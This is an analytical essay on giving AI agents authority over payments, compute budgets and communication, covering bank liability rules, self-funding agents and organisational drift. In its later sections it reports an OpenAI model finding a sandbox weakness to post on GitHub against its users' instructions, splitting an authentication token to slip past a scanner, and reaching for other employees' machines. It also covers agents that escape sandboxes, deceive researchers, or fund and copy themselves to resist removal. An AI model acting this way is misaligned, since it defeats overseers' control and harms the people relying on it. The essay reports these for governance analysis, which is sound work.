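Read-only access prevents the worst outcome, an agent sending money to the wrong person, and still lets customers get help with budgeting. Banks already share data this way with apps like Quicken. National Law Review lists several frauds that become possible once agents can make payments. For instance, criminals might pose as a legitimate agent or manipulate a real one into changing who receives a payment.

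Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents from making transfers. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move customers' money from checking accounts, which pay about 0.1% on average, to alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%. By one estimate, this would cost banks $47 billion a year.

Schwab is developing connections that let outside agents fetch balances and do research but never move money, and it has launched its own AI assistant. If fraud were the only concern, a bank could give each approved agent its own login with a small spending limit. Schwab's restriction may be caution about a new technology, but it also protects Schwab from competition.

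Customers may lose less from the restriction than the $47 billion suggests. A read-only agent could find a better savings account, and the customer could earn nearly all of the extra interest by making one transfer herself. She loses more on frequent tasks, such as paying bills or moving money each week to avoid an overdraft. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Authorising a transfer takes little effort once a year but becomes tedious every week.

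White House AI adviser David Sacks told critics of the agents that cases of customers sharing their logins "are in no way cyberattacks". He argued that banks should support such agents, and give them read-only access if the banks want limits. He called full access with a customer's login "a different risk category".

### How much demand is there?

Companies are building these payment systems before many people use them. OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users and reports that some of their questions are about shopping, but letting an agent pay is a much bigger step than asking which shoes to buy. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025 and had moved away from it by March 2026. Wurster said that Schwab blocks few agents because people aren't using them that way in their financial lives. Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish article on the banks' new terms, cites Sucharita Kodali,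 an analyst at the research firm Forrester, as saying her company's data show that most people don't know what agents are, let alone use them.

Surveys suggest more willingness than this. In research by PYMNTS Intelligence and the payments company Thredd, 63% of consumers said they would let an agent compare credit offers, and 49% said they would let one fill out and submit an application. PYMNTS presents the gap as a limit on what people will delegate. But 49% is high for a step with financial consequences, though people often say in surveys that they would use products they later ignore.

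Figures from companies that sell payment services for agents need some care. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, told investors that over 90% of agents' stablecoin payments recorded on blockchains happen on Base, Coinbase's own network. That percentage doesn't measure how large the market is. He also expects billions of agents to make payments soon, but Coinbase would earn money from them.

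The usefulness argument for giving agents power over money therefore rests mainly on value that companies expect. The manufacturer at least had a record of 300 clean orders before it stopped requiring its manager's approval. Few households have a comparable record for an agent that pays their bills.

### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions?

If a user approves the wrong shoes in ChatGPT Wallet, she keeps her card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as claims over defective goods. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. Neither set of grounds fits an agent's error of judgement well, because the merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

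The main American law on transfers from bank accounts is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. If a thief uses a stolen password, the Act limits the customer's loss to $50 as long as she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it. But under Regulation E, which implements the Act, a transfer generally counts as authorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access. Under the official commentary, this is true even if that person exceeds her instructions. Later transfers are unauthorised only if she has told the bank that the person may no longer make them. If an agent wrongly sends $5,000, she could therefore lose the full amount instead of $50.

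Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* concludes that customers probably wouldn't get their money back, because they handed over the login voluntarily. That reading is reasonable when an agent misunderstands an instruction. It's less clear how the rule applies to software, since Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. A bank would probably argue that the customer gave her password to the company behind the agent, or that the agent was her own tool.

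Banks have tried to use their contracts to settle who is responsible for an agent's transactions. Wells Fargo's new terms, effective 24 November 2026, treat these transactions as the customer's own, even when the agent exceeds its authority. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* says customers accept the terms by continuing to use the service. JPMorgan's revised agreement also makes customers responsible for agents they allow into their accounts. According to More's *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, it took effect on 27 October, but National Law Review gives the date as 1 January 2027. Realtid reports that Citi's terms go further, leaving customers with the loss even if the AI tool leaks their login or is hacked.

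The Act doesn't let customers waive the protections it gives them, so a contract can't remove those protections. That makes Citi's term on hacking look especially open to challenge, because the customer gave her password to an AI company, not to the thief who stole it. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* also cautions that these warnings don't automatically make customers responsible for every loss.

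Wells Fargo also expects customers who withdraw an agent's authority to keep proof and show it on request, because the bank may not see a change made outside its systems. But under the Act, the bank must show that a disputed transfer was authorised. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the information company Wolters Kluwer, raised a harder case, in which a customer can prove that she told the agent to stop but it carries on anyway. Changing the password would be a more reliable way to stop the agent than instructing it.

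South African law, as ENSafrica explains, attributes an automated system's messages to the person the system acts for, unless someone proves that it "did not properly execute" its programming. That test suits conventional software better than an AI agent, because an agent that books the wrong weekend may be running exactly as its developer built it.

Wagman suggests assigning losses in advance to whoever can prevent them most cheaply. Card companies did something similar when they moved certain counterfeit-fraud losses to whichever party hadn't adopted chip technology. By this standard, a user should pay for losses caused by a vague instruction, and the AI company should pay when its agent ignores a clear one. The bank often can't see the instruction, so it's poorly placed to catch the mistake, though it can still delay an unusually large transfer. A New York enforcement attorney on the panel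 that PYMNTS covered also argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

Liability for mistakes would affect how much authority AI companies encourage people to give agents. At present, a company can gain from wider delegation while its customers pay for most of the mistakes. OpenAI takes no share of Wallet purchases for now, but Anews notes that the feature could become a source of revenue. If merchants paid for sales through its agents, OpenAI would have a reason to favour those merchants. Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty to deal with this conflict of interest.

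The manufacturer can't rely on the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. But the manufacturer could ask the agent's supplier to pay for any order that breaks the written mandate. If one order in a thousand does so, at a cost of $200, the supplier would pay an average of 20 cents per order. A supplier might refuse because it fears fraudulent claims, or because it knows its agent breaks mandates more often than once in a thousand orders.

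## What changes when agents control compute or communicate without supervision?

A written mandate can limit what the purchasing agent buys, but the agent also uses computing power and sends messages. More computing power lets it attempt more before anyone checks its work. Its messages can commit the manufacturer to something, or give something away, without any payment showing up in the accounts.

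### Compute budgets

A compute budget is the most computing an agent may use on a job. The deployer can set it as a sum of money, an amount of machine time or a number of agents running in parallel. Ten agents working for an hour may cost the same as one working for ten hours, but the ten can negotiate with ten suppliers at once, while the one can work through a longer problem.

A larger budget helps partly because the agent can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^n. At q = 5%, twenty attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts also make unwanted behavior more likely to succeed, such as finding a gap in the agent's restrictions.

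*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. The models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the argument. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, which ended when it succeeded, spent $300 or had worked for 72 hours. The model could see its remaining budget and hand work to subagents, but it couldn't extend the limits. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, for $218 and $247, and the other models solved none.

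With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved three more. Each successful attempt on those three cost between $363 and $1,384, so the original $300 limit would have stopped all of them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000 and the total for all attempts at over $220,000. If that total includes the benchmark run, the three extra solutions cost about $67,000 each, compared with $10,000 for each of the first two. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures solved none of them.

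A low score on a small budget is therefore weak evidence that an agent can't do something. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Larger budgets don't explain all of these solutions, since other people used other methods. But a deployer that tests an agent on $300 of computing and then gives it $3,000 hasn't tested what the agent can do with the larger budget.

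A fixed budget also depends on measuring spending accurately. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so Epoch's software calculated its spending at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that hit the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the scores afterwards, but they couldn't correct how Astra had paced its spending during the attempts, when its display showed about $140 still available after it had actually spent $300. A manufacturer that caps its agent's computing should ask the cloud provider to enforce the cap using the actual bill.

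### Should an agent set its own budget?

Often a person sets an agent's compute budget and lets the agent decide how to use it. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a prompt tells the agent its budget, which the agent uses by launching "workers". On text problems a worker is a single call to a model, but on programming tasks it is a coding agent that makes many calls. The agent gets an update after each tenth of the budget and an instruction to finish when nine tenths is gone. It can still waste its budget, but it can't exceed it by ignoring the instruction. If it carries on, the system submits the latest worker's output, which may not be the best one.

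There seems to be no well-documented public case of an agent setting its own total budget or asking for a bigger one. Research on a related skill, estimating how much more a task will need, suggests that agents would do it badly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let five models work on tasks without a budget limit. They then replayed each run and, at every step, asked the model to give a range for how much more it would need or to declare the task impossible. In each of the four settings tested, all five models guessed too low more often than too high. On runs that ended in failure, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they usually recognised the failure only in the last fifth.

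In one setting, which resembles the purchasing agent's job, the models managed a simulated warehouse for 24 weeks with limits on cost, time and storage space. On runs that could meet their target, the range the model estimated contained the true remaining need 17% to 50% of the time, depending on the model.

The models in the study are no longer the newest, but if current ones share the bias, a manager who lets the agent name its own budget will often approve too little, then be asked for more when the job is half done and stopping feels wasteful. The estimates may be more useful for ending hopeless jobs. When Lin and colleagues stopped runs that the model had declared impossible, they saved 28% to 64% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) used on failed runs. The success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

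### Agents that pay for their own computing

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that no longer needs anyone to give it a budget, because it earns money online and pays for its own computing. It also copies itself across cloud providers. The paper sets out four levels on the way to such an agent.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
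| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computing that a sponsor pays for | The sponsor closes the program or cancels the accounts |
| 2. Self-funded | Earn, hold and spend enough money to cover its costs | The host shuts down its machine |
| 3. Copying | Set up new copies on other machines and transfer its keys and memory to them | Hosts remove copies faster than the agent makes them |
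| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Rewrite its strategies, tools and code when conditions change | No single party acting alone |

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected income over some period covers its costs for model use, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. If an agent earns $55 a day and spends $40, it saves $1,200 in 80 days, enough to keep it running for 30 days with no income.

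The owner of an ordinary agent can stop it by no longer paying the hosting bill, because the provider will then suspend the account. A self-funded agent pays that bill from its own wallet, so cancelling the owner's card doesn't stop it. Even if the owner also persuaded every customer to leave, the agent in the example would run for another month. The host could still switch off the machine regardless of the agent's balance, and so could an owner who had kept the server login.

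If copies of an agent share a wallet with the developer, the developer can halt them by withdrawing the money, but this isn't possible when each copy has its own wallet. Qu and colleagues also describe a mixed design, in which each copy keeps what it needs and passes part of any surplus to the developer. They expect shared and mixed wallets to appear first because developers profit from them.

Because the funding condition is about averages, an agent can meet it and still run out of money. Suppose the agent receives $550 on one day in ten, at random, instead of $55 every day. If it starts with $400, it has a 35% chance of running out of money before its first payment. With $1,200 in reserve, the chance falls to about 4%.

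### What self-funding agents still lack

Qu and colleagues concede that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long, and they identify four gaps:

- Agents fail at most realistic paid work. The paper cites a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, the test based on freelance projects.
- Few tests measure profit. An agent may finish a job and still spend more on computing than it earns.
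- Agents are unreliable over long periods, because a small early error affects everything that depends on it.
- Agents can't yet modify themselves dependably. A change that fixes one problem may break something that used to work.

The 2.5% figure is out of date, since Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. At the index's average price of $633 per project, an agent paid only for acceptable work would have earned about $16 per attempt at the old rate and $100 at the new one. Model fees run up to $150 per project, so breaking even no longer looks far off. But the estimate holds only if the agent succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, and if clients keep hiring a supplier whose work is unusable about five times out of six.

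Actual earnings look modest. Qu and colleagues cite one developer's LinkedIn post about an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, less than the $40 of costs in the example. They also acknowledge that most agents with their own wallets depend on a single source of income, typically issuing novelty cryptocurrencies.

A line of agent copies persists if it creates new copies faster than hosting companies remove them. If starting a copy costs $1,200, an agent saving $15 a day can afford one every 80 days. Copies that last less than 80 days on average would then leave fewer than one successor each, and the line would eventually die out. If starting a copy costs only $150, hosts would have to remove copies within 10 days on average. This supports Qu and colleagues' suggestion of adding costs and human checks to fully automated purchases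 of computing. For instance, requiring a deposit for new accounts would give hosts more time to find the copies.

Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility. That seems reasonable for an agent that covers its costs in a narrow niche, but they offer much less evidence for one that evades the companies trying to remove it. They consider the objection that cloud providers and governments will prevent such agents, and reply that central control affects how common the agents become, not whether they exist. This may be true, but the number of agents matters a great deal to most people.

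A milder version could arise inside an ordinary company. Suppose the manufacturer lets its purchasing agent spend 5% of the discounts it wins on extra computing. If the discounts come to $800 a day, the agent can spend $40 a day, and its budget grows with its results without anyone approving the increase. The manufacturer can still stop the agent as long as the account is in the manufacturer's name. The manufacturer could also keep most of the benefit and avoid the automatic growth by setting a fixed amount each quarter.

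### Contact with people outside the organisation

A manufacturer's purchasing agent that can email suppliers without sign-off can chase a late delivery overnight, or collect six quotes in the time an employee takes to get one. But the manager can no longer stop a message before it has an effect. A spending limit wouldn't prevent the agent from revealing the highest price the manufacturer would pay, because sending an email costs nothing, and the manufacturer can't take the information back once the supplier has read it.

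OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a message that OpenAI couldn't take back. To test a model built to work alone for very long periods, OpenAI gave it a public contest's task of training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told the model to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing.

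The contest gained a better method, and OpenAI mentions no harm. A confidential price list, once shared, would have been just as hard to take back. The incident also shows that agents and outsiders can influence each other, because the model followed outsiders' instructions instead of those of its own users. A supplier's ordering page could affect a purchasing agent in the same way, even if nobody intended an attack.

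An agent can also gain abilities that its tools lack by communicating with others. Qu and colleagues point to RentAHuman, a platform where agents can hire people for physical tasks. A purchasing agent that can't inspect a warehouse could pay someone $60 to do it. That might be a sensible purchase, but a manager who reviewed only the agent's software tools wouldn't know it was possible.

How much an organisation can do about a bad exchange between agents depends on who runs the other agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings for agents that deal with other agents. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can change or stop any of them. In a marketplace with agreed rules, each company controls only its own agents and relies on the rules for the rest. On the open internet,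 no central authority governs the agents. If a supplier's agent negotiates with a manufacturer's, the manufacturer can read the whole conversation but not the instructions given to the supplier's agent. It can't switch off that agent either, but it can refuse to honour a deal until an employee has confirmed it.

### Messages between an organisation's own agents

Agents that message each other can divide up a job and share what they find, though this doesn't always improve the results. Epoch's agent for the Erdős problems could delegate to subagents, but Adamczewski and Bloom report that this design had done no better than a basic agent on another set of unsolved conjectures. They kept the design in case future models could make better use of it.

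When agents communicate without supervision, a supervisor mainly loses the ability to see why they acted. Suppose the manufacturer's inventory agent miscounts the bolts and tells the purchasing agent that the plant is about to run out. The purchasing log shows an urgent order at a high price. The order looks justified because the mistake is in a message that nobody read. Reading every message soon becomes impractical. If fifty agents each send 20 messages a day, a person spending 15 seconds on each message would need more than four hours to read all 1,000.

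Reid and colleagues also note that agents' messages could drift into forms people can't follow, or hide information in ordinary-looking text. They caution that some oversight methods rely on properties of current models that may not last. Reading messages, for example, works only while agents write in language people understand.

Agents may also communicate without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 test agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

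The manufacturer can rely less on reading agents' messages if it limits what the agents can do as a group. If five purchasing agents each have a $500 limit per order, they can split a $2,400 purchase between them and keep every order under the limit. A weekly limit on their combined spending applies no matter what they tell each other. A spending limit doesn't prevent information leaks, so the manufacturer should also restrict which of its agents can both read confidential files and contact outsiders.

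### How OpenAI withdrew access and partly restored it

The GitHub submission was one of several incidents that led OpenAI to pause internal use of its long-running model. In another, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the server that graded its work. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. Its comments to the user described this as a way around the scanner.

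Checks on single actions often miss this because each step can look acceptable by itself. OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. OpenAI then restored limited access.

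Before doing so, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, after a computing resource it had been using disappeared, the model connected to other machines belonging to the same user and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach machines belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, which did no damage only because the command timed out.

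The second case seems more serious than "low severity" suggests, although the damage would have been confined to one machine. OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed or what share of misbehavior the monitor caught, and it mentions no outside check of the results. It reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access, though that wouldn't include any that went unnoticed.

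The new arrangement also leaves an important decision to the user, who usually wants the job finished. OpenAI calls the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and has been adjusting them to interrupt people less often. If users learn that most alarms are false, they may dismiss them as readily as Anthropic's paid testers approved dangerous commands.

Even so, this is a clear case of a company withdrawing an agent's authority after it had proved useful. OpenAI had announced in May that the same model had disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture, but still paused access when the model got around its restrictions. OpenAI could do this because few people had access and it could close their sessions. The company's difficulties with persistent models continued after the pause, and in August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced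 further safeguards after the Hugging Face attack.

The manufacturer could prepare for a similar pause by keeping its agent on servers and accounts that the company controls, and by having an employee who can still place orders while the agent is off. Otherwise, the company may be technically able to stop the agent but too dependent on it to do so.

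## How can claims of usefulness change what institutions treat as normal?

A company can come to depend on an agent without deciding to. Suppose the manufacturer raises its purchasing agent's $500 limit by 25% after each of ten good quarters. The limit is then $500 × 1.25^10, or about $4,657. The purchasing manager can justify every increase by saying that the agent has handled the current limit well and that orders just above it are still waiting for her approval.

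| Raise | New limit | Increase on the previous limit | Increase on the original limit | Clean orders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $625 | 25% | 25% | 300 |
| 3rd | $977 | 25% | 95% | 469 |
| 4th | $1,221 | 25% | 144% | 586 |
| 7th | $2,384 | 25% | 377% | 1,144 |
| 10th | $4,657 | 25% | 831% | 2,235 |

The last column uses the earlier break-even calculation. It assumes that the average loss from an error stays at 40% of the limit, and that a review still costs $2 and catches 80% of errors.

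Suppose an agent has a $500 limit, and reviewers consider ten requests in turn, each to raise the limit by 25% of its current level. If reviewers refuse only raises of more than 30% over the previous limit, all ten go through and the limit reaches about $4,657. If they refuse to go above twice the original limit, they reject the fourth request and the limit stays at $977. The term "a 25% raise" is also ambiguous, because ten raises of 25% of the original $500 would bring the limit to only $1,750.

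Comparing each new limit with the previous one also makes limits harder to lower. Going from $4,657 back to $500 is an 89% cut, which looks drastic even though everyone once thought $500 was sensible.

If each reviewer considered only the latest increase, nobody decided that the agent should have a $4,657 limit, though that limit may be reasonable. One good quarter is also unlikely to include 2,235 clean orders of about that size. The original limit is more useful as a trigger for a full review than as a permanent cap, since prices rise and a long record can justify more authority.

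### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to accept a growing risk before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process in which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. This can happen without bad faith, and the people who approved the launch believed it was safe.

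*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that four mechanisms make AI developers prone to the same drift: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.

NASA was under pressure to launch because its schedule had slipped several times. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the booster rockets' O-ring seals could fail in freezing weather. Managers overruled them, the launch went ahead, and all seven astronauts died. Previously, people who wanted to launch had to prove that it was safe, but by the time of Challenger, people who wanted a delay had to prove that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues claim that competition has shifted the burden of proof in AI in the same way. But three of the four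 works they cite for this date from 2018 or earlier, before today's AI agents existed. Those works may explain why competition would create this pressure, but they can't show that it has changed how any current company makes decisions.

*Challenger* also illustrates false assurance. Engineers had seen erosion in the O-rings on earlier flights, and each safe return seemed to confirm that the erosion was tolerable. A clean record is evidence of safety, though often weak evidence, so Barkett and colleagues go a little too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but by the rule of three, 24 successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in eight. The record was also less clean than it looked, because the flights with eroded seals were near misses.

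Barkett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI when a company treats a model's test scores and uneventful release as proof that both the model and the tests are sound. They cite the Hugging Face attack as a sign that the danger is real. The attack does support that point, but it also interrupted the run of apparent success that normalization depends on.

The paper's example of structural secrecy is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there were used to handling small faults with informal workarounds, often without reporting them. When a relief valve stuck open, they misunderstood what the reactor was doing, and the information they needed didn't reach anyone who could use it. The evidence about AI companies is mostly public statements by safety researchers who resigned, some of whom said their employers put products first. People who resign in protest aren't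 representative of staff, but they've seen things outsiders haven't.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the closest match to an agent's growing authority. Its MCAS software, which pushed the aircraft's nose down, began as a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing expanded the software's authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable. Boeing employees also did much of the certification work that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, was meant to oversee. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after faulty sensor data triggered the software.

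Barkett and colleagues compare this with AI companies that write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. The conflict of interest is similar, but "erosion" is the wrong word for the AI case, because the aviation regulator had strong powers and delegated them, whereas AI companies have never had an equivalent regulator. Barkett and colleagues recognise that AI lacks a mature safety standard. Without one, it is hard to say what counts as deviance.

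They also acknowledge that their evidence is consistent with normalization but doesn't prove it, and that three well-documented disasters can't show how often drift ends in failure. They cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. If drift is that common, most of it probably doesn't end in disaster.

The analogy holds best where failures are rare and severe. If the purchasing agent orders the wrong bolts, the plant finds out within weeks, and the manager can correct her view of the agent. A large fraud is more like the O-rings, because years of good results may give no sign of it.

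### Competitive pressure and dependence

Normalization can loosen an organisation's standards without anyone noticing, but competition can put pressure on those standards even when people do notice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI systems get better at choosing suppliers, making investments and predicting markets, companies that keep strict human oversight will lose ground to those that give it up, and may eventually be unable to compete.

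This pressure is stronger when oversight makes up more of a company's costs. The manufacturer spends $2 reviewing an order worth perhaps $250, so a rival that skips review can save less than 1% of the order's value. In OpenAI's GDPval test of office work, a professional's review cost $86, while the model's attempt often cost less than a dollar. At those costs, a consultancy that checks every report would struggle to match the prices of one that checks none.

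The rival also has to pay for its own mistakes. If reviewing an order prevents more than $2 of losses on average, the rival that stops reviewing ends up with higher costs, and competition favours the company that keeps reviewing. Competition is most likely to remove valuable oversight when the losses come late or fall on someone else, such as a worker injured by a substandard part.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to society as a whole. They say that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people's work. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and about 70% is consumer spending, which wages largely fund. If AI systems took over most work, people would lose income and bargaining power. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies earning those profits could use them to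 influence policy. Even without AI systems plotting against anyone, people could stay rich but no longer steer the economy or, in a worse outcome, become unable to afford basic needs.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper mainly about national security, describes how such a transition could become very hard to reverse. AI systems start by writing emails, then run departments, and eventually manage supply chains too complicated for any person to follow. Each step seems sensible because it saves time or money. Competitors need more AI to keep pace, while people lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off would then be like shutting down a power grid.

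Skills can begin to disappear before an agent takes over the work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that companies and workers have less reason to invest in training for a job they expect AI to do soon.

An invented example shows how losing staff makes it more expensive for the manufacturer to stop using the agent. While its three human buyers are still employed, it can return the work to them as soon as the agent becomes the worse option. Suppose that after they leave, hiring and training replacements would cost $90,000. If the manufacturer wants to recover that money within a year, it should keep using the agent even if the agent costs up to $7,500 a month more than human buyers would. Keeping one experienced buyer who could train others would lower this threshold, but her salary will look like waste whenever the agent is working well.

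These papers rely mostly on reasoning about incentives. The disempowerment thesis rests on the premise that economies and governments are now "fairly aligned" with what people want. Kulveit and colleagues don't measure this, and there's evidence against it. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that a majority of citizens generally loses when it disagrees with economic elites or organised interests. If ordinary people had little influence even when the economy depended on their work, that dependence may have protected them less than the thesis implies, and they would have less influence to lose.

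Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection in a footnote, where they say they don't claim that these systems satisfy people completely or in every instance, only that AI threatens the mechanisms that maintain some degree of alignment. This reasonably defends the direction of the change they predict, but it doesn't establish its size.

They also consider the objection that people would notice and coordinate to stop it, but reply that this may not work because companies that profit from automation can use their money to influence politics and public opinion. Hendrycks and colleagues are more dismissive of voluntary halts. They argue that militaries want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, and that no country would trust a treaty it couldn't verify.

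### What happened in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The statement describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours the same day.

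OpenAI had already slowed down, but only after the Hugging Face attack in July. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. The company also cited early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

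OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. If that date is right, OpenAI took more than two weeks to pause training.

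OpenAI used teams of agents to test its repairs. The Tribune reports that some agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, and when training resumed after the pause, it added a new restriction that barred its frontier models from accessing the internet.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because of internal tests, not an incident. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays press reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and act beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes a milder explanation from OpenAI, that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". Gangwar adds that observers had expected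 the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help. This is the best counterexample to the idea that usefulness always outweighs other concerns, because OpenAI gave up a promising product over doubts about how it would use its authority.

The delay was short, though. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about two and a half to seven weeks after 6.1 was due, depending on the planned date in October. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), 6.2 is OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring in response. The release could mean that the safeguards had become adequate, or that OpenAI had become willing to accept more risk. Comparing how well 6.1 and 6.2 stay within their authorisation on the same tests would help show which explanation is right.

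La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has moved pretraining of its next leading model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the costly first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. For 14 days after training each new model, Anthropic also won't use it for research on the next one's capabilities. Amodei calls the delay proactive and says no specific incident prompted it. That is fair if he means that no single event caused it, but Bloomberg notes that both companies had reported a series of security incidents before they called for a slower pace.

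Outsiders can't easily check the delay. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter writer notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The writer still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The writer also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research inside the company has continued, which will recover some of the lost time.

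So companies can reverse course, and some did so before a product caused harm, which shows that drift does not go only one way. But these pauses affected the training and release of models, not the permissions that customers had already given their agents. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code, so many users stopped approving actions individually just as developers were becoming more cautious. Banks did the opposite in October and blocked customers' agents, although no one had confirmed any losses.

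### Did slowing down cost them their lead?

The companies that slowed down did bear costs. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. A rival that didn't monitor its models could use that computing power for other things.

Investors don't seem to have punished this caution. UA.News reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing in history, less than a month after disclosing the delay in its filing. However, the two companies slowed down within months of each other and only for weeks at a time, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a company that slowed down alone for a year.

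ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenges the main objection to a longer American slowdown, which is that Chinese companies would take the lead. It estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If American labs held new models back for six extra months, Chinese labs would have roughly six months' less progress to learn from, so the gap might barely change.

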